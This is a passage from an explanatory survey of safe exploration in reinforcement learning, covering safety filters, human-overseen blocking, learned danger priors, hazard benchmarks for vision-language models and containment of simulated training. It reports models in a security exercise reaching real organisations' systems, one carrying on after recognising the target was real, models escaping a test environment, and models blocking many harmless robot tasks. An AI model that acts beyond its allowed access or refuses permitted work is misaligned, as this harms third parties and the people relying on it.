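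Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated balancing tasks. In three of them, the best policy had to work close to the safety limit, for example by swinging a pole as far as possible without letting it drop to the horizontal. CRABS caused no violations in any of the four runs per task. Even on the simple pendulum, earlier methods needed at least 80 unsafe runs. Two of the methods in the comparison had also received 40,000 steps of recorded data, and the unsafe steps in that data weren't counted as violations. In two tasks, however, an ordinary algorithm without safety constraints ended with a higher reward than CRABS.

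This is good evidence that an agent can learn near a limit without crossing it, but only in small problems. The states had two to four dimensions, and Luo and Ma found it much harder to learn an accurate model with more. They also offer no formal guarantee, since nobody knows how to make a neural network's predictions reliably calibrated, and the set of networks is only an approximation. When they replaced the learned h with one they had designed by hand, the agent broke the limits many times and earned little reward, so a good h is evidently difficult to write even for a pole on a cart.

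Oh and colleagues separate the two jobs by first training a filter and then training the agent behind it with an ordinary algorithm. They prove that if the filter is perfect, meaning that it blocks every unsafe action and nothing else, the agent can eventually do as well as the best policy that never fails. This is because the agent can still take every safe action, and the filter replaces every unsafe action it proposes with a safe one. The proof answers a common objection that filters necessarily reduce performance, though only for a perfect filter.

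Their experiments used a simulated car with more than 40 sensor readings, well beyond the scale of CRABS. In one task it drove to a goal past pillars, and in the other it circled quickly inside a square wall. They compared two filters:

- The value-based filter asks a neural network whether the proposed action is safe. Errors in the network let some collisions through, although fewer than either of two standard algorithms caused.
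- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a cautious fallback policy. It allows the action only if the car comes to a stop without an accident. This filter had no violations in either task across five runs, over 100,000 training steps in one task and 150,000 in the other.

With both filters, agents earned at least as much reward as agents without them. In the circling task, the rollout-based filter also sped up learning, probably because the agent spent no time on runs that ended at the wall.

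The count of zero collisions leaves out any that happened during the 2 million simulated steps that Oh and colleagues had already spent training the fallback policy and its network. The car was simulated too, so the filter could presumably predict its motion with the same physics that the simulation used. The method also needs a state in which the agent is certain to be safe. For a car or a delivery robot, that can be standing still, but a drone can't stop its motors in mid-air.

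*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same arrangement to train robots that compete against each other. Each agent learns with its own safety filter in place, and receives no information about the filter and no extra penalty for triggering it.

Derajić and colleagues measured the accuracy of learned filters more broadly, on 15 simulated systems ranging from a pendulum to a quadrotor. To label a training state, their method searches through sequences of extreme actions, such as full braking or full acceleration, and records how far from danger the best sequence can keep the system. The false-safe rate, the share of states classified as safe from which the system still broke the constraint, averaged less than 1.2 per cent on every system. The false-unsafe rate, the share of states classified as unsafe that were in fact safe, ranged from about 1 to 11 per cent. Networks trained without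 the labels did much worse, with false-safe rates above 75 per cent on four systems.

The share of runs that end in disaster may differ from the 1 per cent false-safe rate, because the test used a random sample of states and a trained agent may spend most of its time in a small part of the space. The errors probably lie near the boundary of the safe set. If so, a robot that works at the edge of a dock will encounter them more often than one that stays in the aisles.

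### How filters fail, and how it shows

A filter prevents only the accidents its designers thought of. Alshiekh and colleagues put a shield on an agent playing Seaquest, in which a submarine collects divers. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface without divers while it still had enough oxygen. The agent never broke either rule, but the shield did nothing about the other objects the submarine had to avoid. Similarly, a filter built around the dock edge would not stop the robot from driving into the gap behind a departing lorry if the model treated the lorry as floor. An omission like this doesn't appear in the filter's records, because they count only violations of the listed rules. Somebody has to record accidents separately and look for those that happened while the filter recorded no violations.

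A wrong model is easier to detect. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. In their game, anything outside the model counts as a win for the agent, so the shield doesn't guard against it. If the floor is more slippery than the engineers assumed, for example, the robot may already be unable to avoid failure in a state that the filter treats as safe. Engineers can detect such an error when observations differ from predictions, as when the robot stops later than it should or h becomes negative although the filter was working.

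This happened harmlessly when Derajić and colleagues tested their filter on a real robot. In ten trials, one or two pedestrians deliberately walked into the robot's path, and it avoided them every time. But in the run they describe in detail, h dipped slightly below zero as the pedestrians passed. They had trained the filter for an ideal robot, but the real one had slipping tyres, imperfect motors, and a noisy and delayed view of the pedestrians. Because they expected some mismatch, they had made the robot and the pedestrians a few centimetres larger in training than in reality, which absorbed the error.

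*Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a filter that simulates a four-legged robot's next five footsteps. The paper separately counts plans that break a safety rule in the simulation and real contacts with an obstacle. Contact after a plan that broke no rule would suggest that the model was wrong. Engineers can also build uncertainty about the model into the calculation. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a shield can keep the probability of failure below a chosen limit when nobody knows the exact odds of each outcome, as long as the true odds lie within the range that the engineers specify.

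Sensor errors are harder to notice, because the filter calculates h from the sensor readings. If the readings place the robot 20 centimetres further from the edge than it is, h can remain positive until the robot falls. A delay has a similar effect. At 1.5 m/s, a position reading that is a tenth of a second old is wrong by 15 centimetres. A safety margin covers such errors only up to its own size, and an independent measurement, such as a camera above the dock, may be the only way to discover that the margin is too small.

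Each margin makes the safe set smaller. A robot that had to stay 1.425 metres from the edge at any speed would never fall, but it also couldn't load a lorry. This is another reason to include speed in h. At 0.5 m/s the robot needs only 0.225 metres to stop, so it can approach the edge if it slows down.

An over-cautious filter can look good if researchers report only violations. In Derajić and colleagues' comparison, filters trained on labels from a more conventional search classed no state as safe for three of the 15 systems. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that had to jump across a gap. A filter designed only to prevent failure rarely let the robot complete the jump in 1,000 simulated attempts. Another filter, which also required the robot to reach the far side, often got it across but left it liable to fall on landing. The most successful filter required it to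 cross, land safely and stay safe afterwards. The researchers distinguished these cases by counting how often the robot avoided failure, how often it crossed and how often it did both.

Designers can also reward a filter for interfering less. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the filter itself by reinforcement learning and gives it a bonus whenever it leaves the proposed action almost unchanged. A filter can still stop a robot in front of an obstacle with no permitted way forward, a problem that *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) does not solve.

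## Taking knowledge of danger from people, earlier tasks and text

A filter built from written rules guards only against dangers that somebody has written down. The edge of a loading dock is easy to describe, but it is much harder to define every way a robot might hurt a colleague walking past with a ladder, even though anyone watching would probably see the accident coming. Several methods try to give an agent this kind of knowledge without a formal definition.

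### A person who blocks dangerous actions

The most direct method is to have a person watch the agent and block its dangerous actions. Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2017 on the Atari games Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person saw every state and the agent's proposed action, with the games running slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty.

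Each decision also produced a training example, consisting of the state, the proposed action and whether the person had blocked it. Saunders and colleagues used these examples to train a classifier to imitate the person. The classifier then took over and checked every action for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the games running at normal speed. Since a missed catastrophe is much worse than a needlessly blocked move, they started with a classifier that blocked almost anything suspicious and relaxed it only as much as the agent needed to learn the game.

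In Pong the catastrophe was entering the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. The agents caused no catastrophes in either game and still learned to play well. In Road Runner the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The method cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but that is still one death every 10,000 frames, and training runs for millions of frames. The classifier made mistakes in situations unlike the ones it had trained on.

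All three catastrophes were locally avoidable, so the person only had to notice when one was about to happen. But someone supervising a fast, heavily loaded robot would have to step in well before it reached the edge, which takes some skill in judging braking distance.

The classifier has to stay in place after the agent has mastered its task. Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained Pong agent still tried to enter the forbidden zone, with the classifier there to stop it. They varied whether the agent's network was still learning, and whether the agent picked its actions partly at random or always took the most probable action under its policy.

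| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Network still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Actions partly random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices led to more attempts while it was still learning, so randomness was probably not the main cause. The attempts disappeared only when learning stopped as well, which suggests that the agent kept forgetting what it had learned about the zone. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability that its policy assigned to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. A long run without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a learning agent no longer needs supervision.

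The Pong classifier also worked on agents it had never overseen. One of them had previously trained on a version of the game that rewarded entering the forbidden zone, and the classifier stopped that agent every time too. At least for a danger this simple, a company could pay for the supervision once and reuse the classifier.

### The cost of watching

The amount of supervision depends on how often the agent gets into trouble. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

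C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of attempted catastrophes that the classifier needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to sit through for each of them. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. This gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The figure is low because a beginner at Pong constantly blunders into the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempted catastrophe. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. So collecting examples of danger takes more human time when the agent is safer.

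Dangers that are hard to reach cause the same difficulty. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to oversee those frames. They suggest starting with an agent that seeks out danger while the person blocks its dangerous actions, which lowers ρ. Another option is to call the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory. This saves a lot of time, but the system that decides when to call must never miss a new danger.

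### Judging behaviour that has not happened

Most of those 110 days would go on watching an agent do nothing wrong. It would be quicker to show the person invented scenes, including dangerous ones. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method for this at Berkeley and DeepMind, which they call ReQueST. It has three stages:

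1. The system records what happens in the environment and trains a model that can generate sequences of states.
2. It uses the model to invent behaviour and asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the questions continue until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
3. The agent plans its actions, using the model to predict where they lead and the networks to judge the result.

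Most randomly invented scenes would be uninformative, so the system generates four kinds of behaviour: behaviour for which the networks' ratings differ, behaviour unlike anything the person has already labelled, behaviour rated as excellent, and behaviour rated as terrible. The excellent examples expose mistakes in the ratings that the agent would otherwise exploit. The terrible ones supply the dangerous states that a sensible agent rarely visits. In a car-racing game, leaving out the terrible examples did more damage than leaving out any other kind.

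Reddy and colleagues tested safety on a simple map with a goal and a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. Methods that could only get feedback on places the agent had visited collected no information about the trap, and their agents ended up in it 75 per cent of the time. With ReQueST, the networks correctly classified every unsafe state in the test data, and the agent never entered the trap.

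The conditions were very favourable, though. A program stood in for the person and always gave the right label. The researchers wrote the model of movement by hand and let the system request labels for any point on the map, even points the agent could not have reached in one step. In the racing game, where a state is an image, the same freedom produced scenes that were hard to interpret, so they had to restrict the system to sequences that were possible under its model. That model had learned from random driving, which can itself be dangerous.

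About two years later, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with real people, in a setting much like the loading dock. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without walls, where it could fall off the side. Twenty contractors first spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to avoid falling. Their recordings trained a model to predict what the agent would see. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching clips generated by the model and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing, with negative values close to the edge.

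The finished agent collected two apples on average. The whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard algorithm, depending on the size of the arena. Most of the remaining falls happened while the contractors were exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before. It had learned to keep away from the edge without any example of a fall, presumably because the contractors' curves turned negative before the edge.

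The standard algorithm in this comparison received a penalty of 1 for each fall. Rahtz and colleagues also tried penalties of 5 and 10, but the algorithm then failed to learn the task at all, much like the drone that became unstable under large penalties.

This is probably the strongest evidence that people can teach an agent about a drop without a person or machine having to fall. However, it took 170 hours of work for one small arena with apples and an edge, and a warehouse contains many more things.

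### Caution from earlier tasks

An agent that has already learned several tasks in the same building may not need to ask a person what is dangerous. Running into a wall, for example, is a mistake whichever shelf a robot is driving to. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) uses what such tasks have in common to identify actions that are generally bad.

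Their method starts with the Q-values the agent learned for each earlier task. For every state and action, it measures how far the action's value falls below that of the best action in that state. It then selects the actions for which this gap is large on average and similar across tasks. A collision with a wall meets both conditions, but a wrong turn usually doesn't, because it is bad only for some destinations.

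Next, the method estimates the reward that must have produced those values. In Q-learning, a correct Q(s, a) equals r + γ max Q(s′, a′), so the reward is

r = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′).

The agent uses these estimated rewards to learn an additional set of Q-values, called the prior, which describes danger without reference to any goal. When it later explores a new task, it checks most of its exploratory actions, usually 95 per cent, against the prior. If an action scores below the average for that state, the agent rejects it and picks another at random. It leaves the rest unchecked so that it can still try every action eventually.

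Karimpanal and colleagues calculate how much this helps. Suppose a state has A possible actions, of which U are unsafe. Let C be the probability that the prior recognises an unsafe action and p the share of exploratory actions that it checks. Compared with ordinary random exploration, the probability of an unsafe action is multiplied by

1 − p(AC − U)/(A − U).

With four actions, one of them unsafe, and p at 0.95, a perfect prior reduces unsafe exploration to 5 per cent of its former level. If the prior identifies only 90 per cent of unsafe actions, unsafe exploration falls to about 18 per cent. A prior that identifies 25 per cent of unsafe actions is no better than chance, and one that identifies fewer makes exploration more dangerous.

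In a grid of rooms and corridors, an agent that had learned to reach four destinations bumped into obstacles much less often while learning to reach a fifth. The prior also reduced accidents on an island surrounded by water and in a simulated robot task with 12 hazards. In the robot task, an algorithm with a multiplier on safety violations was much safer still but poor at reaching the goal. It had direct access to a measure of violations, which the prior did not need.

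The prior is also tied to the layout it came from. When the researchers added or removed a few obstacles, starting from the old prior helped the agent learn a new one. When they moved most of the obstacles two squares up and two to the right, starting from the old prior was slightly worse than starting from nothing. If a company rearranged its shelves, its robot could therefore be cautious in the wrong places.

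Somebody also has to make the mistakes that the original knowledge comes from. The agents in the grid learned their first four tasks by trial and error, with a penalty for each collision. That is acceptable when the mistakes are bumps against a wall. But a robot that learned about the danger of a loading dock this way would have fallen while learning its earlier tasks, unless it learned those in a simulator.

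### Fear from a few examples

People and other social animals can learn to fear something from others' warnings. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) built an agent that receives a small set of examples as a rough equivalent of a parent's warning.

The researchers used a 3D environment called Sidewalk, where entering a fatal area ends the episode but brings no penalty, so an ordinary algorithm has no direct signal that anything went wrong. They prepared 38 short sequences in which an agent enters the fatal area within three moves, and 38 in which it moves elsewhere. A neural network with a memory learned to tell the two apart. While the learning agent explored, the network compared its most recent observations with the stored examples, and the agent received a negative reward when their similarity to the dangerous examples exceeded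 a threshold.

Comparing sequences rather than single images turned out to matter. In an earlier version, the network compared single images, and the agent received a small penalty almost constantly. The quickest way to stop the penalties was to end the episode, so the agent headed for the fatal area. Its episodes lasted an average of 61 steps out of a possible 150, compared with 115 for an agent without the fear penalty.

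With sequences, the average rose to 129 steps at a low threshold and 135 at a medium one. At a high threshold it was 108, shorter than without fear. Sanchez and colleagues describe the method as a way to deter an agent from fatal states it has never experienced, and the 38 examples do give the agent a warning before its first accident. But an episode shorter than 150 steps had to end at the goal or in the fatal area, and the agents hardly ever reached the goal. Their average reward was 0.001 or less, whereas earlier methods that could draw on a known good policy scored about 0.77. So the agents almost certainly kept dying during training, only somewhat later in each episode.

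A few examples can therefore shift an agent's behaviour in the right direction, but this experiment is far from preventing a catastrophe. The threshold has no obviously correct setting. A low threshold makes the agent avoid harmless situations that slightly resemble the examples, which the researchers compare to an anxiety disorder, while a high one lets it ignore real danger that looks slightly different from them.

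### Asking for help

So far, people have had to decide when to step in or what to show the agent. An agent that could tell when it needed advice would save them much of that work. Plaut and colleagues prove that this approach can succeed under certain conditions.

In their model, the agent faces a series of T situations. In each one it either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, but the agent never sees this probability. The mentor follows a fixed rule and doesn't have to be perfect. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, minus the agent's own.

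The agent must also be able to apply an answer to similar situations. If x and x′ are two situations, written as lists of n numbers, then using the mentor's answer for x′ in situation x may increase the risk by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. If the mentor tells the robot to brake one metre from the edge, braking should be nearly as good an idea at 95 centimetres. The assumption fails if the numbers leave out something important. A robot with no way to detect water would see a wet floor and a dry one as the same situation, although the mentor might brake much earlier on the wet one.

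These two ingredients aren't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of situations can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one region from an answer in another and has to guess wherever it hasn't asked.

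Suppose there are 10,000 regions and L is 1. A wrong action then adds at most 1 in 20,000 to the risk, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that guesses wrong half the time makes about 500,000 mistakes in a million steps, so its probability of surviving them all is about e^(−12.5), or 4 in a million.

The positive result therefore adds a third condition, that the mentor's rule belongs to a known family of rules simple enough for a learner to identify in an ordinary setting where mistakes are harmless. The agent then asks for help for two reasons:

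- It asks at random with a small probability. Each answer counts against the candidate rules that would have chosen differently, so the agent relies more and more on rules that agree with the mentor.
- It asks when the situation is unfamiliar, meaning that the mentor has never recommended the action it is considering in any situation close to this one.

The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the harm from each mistake. Together they ensure the regret shrinks to zero as T grows, at a rate of roughly T^(−1/(2n+1)). Unlike the usual guarantees in learning theory, this one limits the total risk over the run.

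The share of situations in which the agent asks also falls to zero. In a longer run, the agent can ask random questions with a lower probability because it has more opportunities to ask them. It eventually stops asking about unfamiliar situations because each answer covers a neighbourhood, and a limited space contains a limited number of neighbourhoods. For longer runs the algorithm makes the neighbourhoods smaller, but their number still grows more slowly than T.

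The decline can be very slow. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of questions is T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the length of the run and n is how many numbers are needed to describe the situation. When n is one, making the run a million times longer cuts the bound by a factor of ten. When n is ten, it cuts the bound by only about 28 per cent. These are upper limits, and a practical agent could do better, but a robot with a camera needs far more than ten numbers to describe what it sees.

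The theorem also compares the agent with a mentor who faces exactly the same situations. If the robot has already accelerated towards the edge, the theorem compares it with a mentor moving at the same speed and doesn't penalize the earlier acceleration. Plaut and colleagues leave open the problem of an agent that must also earn reward in an environment where some actions are irreversible.

### Danger knowledge from text

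People have written about far more accidents than any robot could experience, and language models train on much of that text. Vision-language models, which also accept images, can apply what they learned from it to a scene in front of a camera. An agent could in principle query such a model about whether an action is dangerous, without taking up a mentor's time. To prevent an accident, the model has to recognise the hazard and the robot has to act differently as a result.

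Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) score these two abilities separately in *EmbodiSafety*. They gave models 1,632 tasks, each with an instruction for a robot and one or more images. The model had to choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask for missing information or proceed with precautions. In tasks with a sequence of images, it could also choose to recover from a failure or call a human. It then had to name the hazard and propose a next action. For each of three models, the table gives the percentage of image sequences in which the model passed each check and all the checks before it.

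| Model | Right type of response | Hazard also correct | Action also workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.4 | 67.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.6 | 40.4 | 26.9 |

The gap between recognising a hazard and handling it was widest in tasks that called for precautions. Even when GPT-6 Astra identified the hazard and chose the right type of response, its proposal was inadequate in 27.1 per cent of cases, compared with 20.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The marking was also lenient. A model passed if it listed at least half of the necessary precautions, so a passing proposal could still omit one needed to prevent a catastrophe.

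The best models seldom went ahead when they shouldn't have. Claude Opus 5.5 simply proceeded in 3.4 per cent of the sequences that required a refusal, a question, precautions or human help, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 7.0 per cent. They held up harmless tasks much more often, in 42.1 and 26.3 per cent of cases respectively. Extra training can make a model more cautious. After Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, it never agreed to a harmful request in the image sequences, but it restricted 71.9 per cent of the harmless tasks. It also called for human help in 55.6 per cent of the situations it could have recovered from by itself, up from 7.1 per cent.

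All the images came from a video generator, and no robot carried out any of the proposals. Some of the scores may also reflect the wording of the instructions more than an understanding of the scene. GPT-5.6 Sol got 32.3 per cent of the single-image tasks completely right without the image, compared with 50.3 per cent with it.

*SafetyALFRED* (2026) comes closer to testing action, because the models had to plan a robot's task and deal with hazards along the way. Models that identified hazards well in still images often ignored them while planning, possibly because they were focused on the task. Adding a second model that only looked for hazards helped a great deal in some cases. Its advice raised the share of misused-appliance hazards that Qwen 3 VL 32B dealt with from 0.7 per cent to 71.1 per cent. But across all hazards, the two-model arrangement identified 57.2 per cent and dealt with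 only 32.5 per cent, even with extra information about the scene.

The second model can be small. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes guard models with 2 and 4 billion parameters that check a robot's proposed actions for hazards and explain any they find. They performed about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their training data included scenes in which a hazard is present but the proposed action doesn't trigger it, which should make a guard less likely to flag every action near a knife or a socket. Such a guard has the same role as a safety filter, but uses knowledge from text and images instead of a model of the robot's motion. It could probably identify the edge of a dock as dangerous for a delivery robot, but nothing in these results suggests that it could also calculate that a robot moving at 1.5 m/s has to brake 1.425 metres before the edge.

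Some robots have no separate planner and instead use a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into movements. Developers usually adapt the model to a robot by training it on demonstrations. *HazardArena* (2026) tests such models on pairs of scenes, one safe and one dangerous, that require nearly the same movements. Training on safe demonstrations alone made the models better at the safe tasks but also more likely to carry out the dangerous ones. This may be because the training taught them how to perform a movement but not when to refrain from it. Two remedies helped only partly. A vision-language model that checked actions at run time failed to recognise some hazards, and models trained on examples of refusal tended to react to superficial features of the scene. The same problems appeared on a physical robot arm.

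These experiments all involve robots, so they provide little evidence about software agents, whose dangerous actions may be commands that look harmless on a screen. Saunders and colleagues point out that in some environments a system can block any action unfamiliar to it and let a person review it later. This is more practical for a software agent, which can usually wait an hour for permission to delete a database, than for a robot already rolling towards the edge of a dock.

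## Letting the agent fail in simulation

A simulated robot can roll off a simulated dock thousands of times, and each fall takes only a little computing time. This gives the agent the experience that rules, demonstrations and warnings can only substitute for. But the falls have to happen only in the simulator, often enough for the agent to learn from them, and with enough variety that what it learns still applies at a dock it has never seen.

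### Keeping the failures inside

*Online Learning 2*, a post that develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, divides learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent may cause catastrophes and observe the results, because they happen only in a simulation. In the deployment phase, it must almost always avoid them. According to the post, this stops working if the agent can escape the simulation, because its training failures are then no longer harmless.

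This is a minor concern with the delivery robot, because a program that steers a simulated robot can't move the real one unless somebody connects it to the motors. Software agents are harder to contain, because the commands an agent types into a practice computer would work just as well on a real one.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case where the containment failed. The company had given its models security exercises that involved breaking into the systems of fictional companies. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the exercises had left the internet available. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations.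 These were tests of finished models, but training in a simulator relies on the same kind of barrier.

For most of each run, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. When there were signs that the targets were real, each model responded differently. One recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs but carried on. Another reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The third stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions about the models from three isolated incidents, but they are enough to show that a designer can't count on an agent to notice that it has left the simulation.

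Anthropic concludes that developers should check every route to the internet before a run, monitor the logs during it, and secure test environments as carefully as any other system. Even a correctly configured barrier can fail. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

### Making rare disasters common

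Failures in a closed simulation are harmless, but they can still be rare. If the shortcut past the dock causes one fall in 10,000 trips, a faithful simulator will produce falls at the same rate. Simulating enough trips to see falls is practical at that rate, but usually not at one accident in a billion trips, the target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest for driving.

The designer can get more falls out of the same number of trips by choosing where each trip starts, for example two metres from the edge with the robot already moving. Ferguson and Law (2018) automated this choice in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*. They trained a simulated car to reach a target without hitting the boundaries or another car that moved at random. It still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps. They suspected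 that it was forgetting about crashes as they became rarer, so they tried catastrophe replay. They saved the starting state of every episode that ended with a negative reward and began some later episodes from these states. Lipton and colleagues had only shown their agent old records of catastrophes more often, whereas this car had to drive from the same starting state again with its current policy.

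The car became more cautious, but its average reward didn't improve. Average reward is an imprecise measure of safety in this task. Reaching the target earned a reward of 1 and crashing earned −1, so slower or missed arrivals could have cancelled out the benefit of fewer crashes. The car may also have become too cautious, because an agent that meets danger more often in training than it would in reality can overestimate the risk.

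Reweighting corrects the estimated failure rate when a simulation makes dangerous situations more common than they are in reality. Suppose one trip in 1,000 crosses a wet floor, and the robot falls on a tenth of those trips and on no others, so it falls once in 10,000 trips. If the designer makes the floor wet on half of the simulated trips, the robot falls once in 20. Wet floors are 500 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each fall should count as 1/500 of a fall. The estimate is then 1/20 × 1/500, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate. In general, each situation gets the weight p/q, where p is how often it occurs in reality and q is how often it occurs in simulation.

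*Online Learning 2* contains a proof of how much this can save. A learner tries out K ready-made policies during the exploration phase and then has to pick one. (Theorists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine.) Each policy's score is its reward, which is at most b, minus its risk of catastrophe divided by τ. This τ is the risk tolerance, and it can be extremely small. The learner wants to end up within ε of the best score. If it meets situations at their natural frequency, the number of trials that a standard algorithm needs is proportional to

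K × (b + 1/τ)² / ε².

With b at 1 and a risk tolerance of one in a million, the bracket comes to about a million. Now suppose that the learner draws situations from a guess about where catastrophes happen, reweights them, and never counts a penalty of more than a(b + ε) for any one of them. The number of trials is then proportional to

K × (b + a(b + ε))² / ε²,

and τ has disappeared. The constant a measures how bad the guess may be. For every policy, the guess has to give each situation at least 1/a of the probability that it has among that policy's real catastrophes. With b at 1, ε at 0.1 and a at 10, the bracket is 12. The real saving is probably smaller than the two formulas imply, since the discussion under the post suggests that a better proof would get rid of the squares.

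Capping the penalty understates how bad the worst policies are, but it can't change which policies score near the top. The proof assumes that at least one policy carries no risk, and such a policy scores at least zero. Any policy within ε of the best must therefore score more than −ε. Since it earns at most b, its average penalty must be less than b + ε, which is too low for the cap to affect its score.

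The result also requires the learner to know how often each situation will occur in deployment. The hardest condition to meet is probably that the guess must contain some truth for every policy and every situation. If nobody thought of a lorry pulling away while the robot is boarding it, the guess gives that situation a probability of zero, no value of *a* is large enough, and the guarantee no longer holds.

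*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) is a theoretical study of a learner that has no safe place to practise and no mentor to ask, and whose actions can cause irreparable damage. It includes a cautious algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero as long as the situations the learner faces come from a fixed distribution.

Christiano's model of learning with catastrophes assumes an oracle, such as a person, who can examine any record of what an agent observed and did and judge whether it was catastrophic. The agent can't consult the oracle while acting. But the oracle can judge invented records as well as real ones, so training can begin searching for catastrophes before the agent has done anything in the real world.

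In principle, the trainer would run the agent in every possible environment before each real episode. If any run ended in catastrophe, the agent would train on that record with a reward of −1, and the search would start again. Christiano argues that a competent learner would need only a limited number of these corrections. But nobody can search every environment, so he suggests training a second program, the adversary, to play the part of the environment:

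1. The agent and the adversary take turns, with the agent choosing actions and the adversary choosing what happens next.
2. If the result is catastrophic, the agent trains on the record with a reward of −1, the adversary trains on it with a reward of +1, and the count of games goes back to zero.
3. If the result isn't catastrophic, the adversary gets −1 and tries again.
4. Once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the agent goes on to a real episode.

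The hope is that if a skilled adversary can't cause a catastrophe, real situations can't either. Christiano wrote that the approach has serious problems and that he didn't expect it to work on its own.

The model works only if the oracle is right. A person can tell that a robot has driven off a dock, but a more powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless, so Christiano proposes that people judge such systems with help from other AI. The model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. This is not literally true at the dock, because a lorry could hit the platform and knock off even a parked robot. Christiano therefore counts a record as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in response to plausible observations.

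### Varying the situations

A robot that has fallen off one simulated dock many times may have learned only about that dock. The usual remedy is to train it on many different layouts. In 2019, Kenton and colleagues tested how many layouts an agent needs before it can avoid the same danger in a place it hasn't seen. They kept the physics constant and varied only the starting arrangement. (Varying the physics as well is a way of coping with differences between the simulator and reality.)

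The first environment was a five-by-five grid with one lava square and one goal. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for stepping onto the lava, and the episode ended after 50 steps if it did neither. In the harder version, the agent could see only the three-by-three area around it and had to uncover the rest of the map as it moved. After training, each agent got one attempt at each unfamiliar grid, where running out of time was an acceptable failure but touching the lava was not.

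A standard DQN still stepped onto the lava in some of the new grids after training on 1,000 different ones. It could also perform perfectly on its training grids and fail dangerously elsewhere, so a clean record in training says little about new layouts. Kenton and colleagues compared the DQN with several modified versions:

- One version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage it from memorising.
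- Two versions combined nine separately trained networks. One averaged their estimates of each action's value and the other took a majority vote.
- Another added a blocker, a classifier trained on the catastrophes from the training grids. If the blocker rejected the agent's preferred action, the agent tried its next choice, and the episode ended if no action was acceptable.
- The last combined the blocker with the average of nine networks.

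Most of these modifications reduced the number of catastrophes, even with very few training grids. In one grid that Kenton and colleagues show, one of the nine networks would have sent the agent into the lava, but the average of all nine did not. With more than 100 training grids, however, the agent that used the blocker solved fewer new grids than the plain DQN, possibly because the blocker often rejected safe moves.

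For CoinRun, Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels and combined their decisions by vote or by averaging. The combined agents fell into lava about as often as a single agent, and slightly less often when trained on 10 levels. Dropout did worse than the single agent. The researchers attributed this to the delay between making a fatal jump and landing in the lava, a delay the grids don't have.

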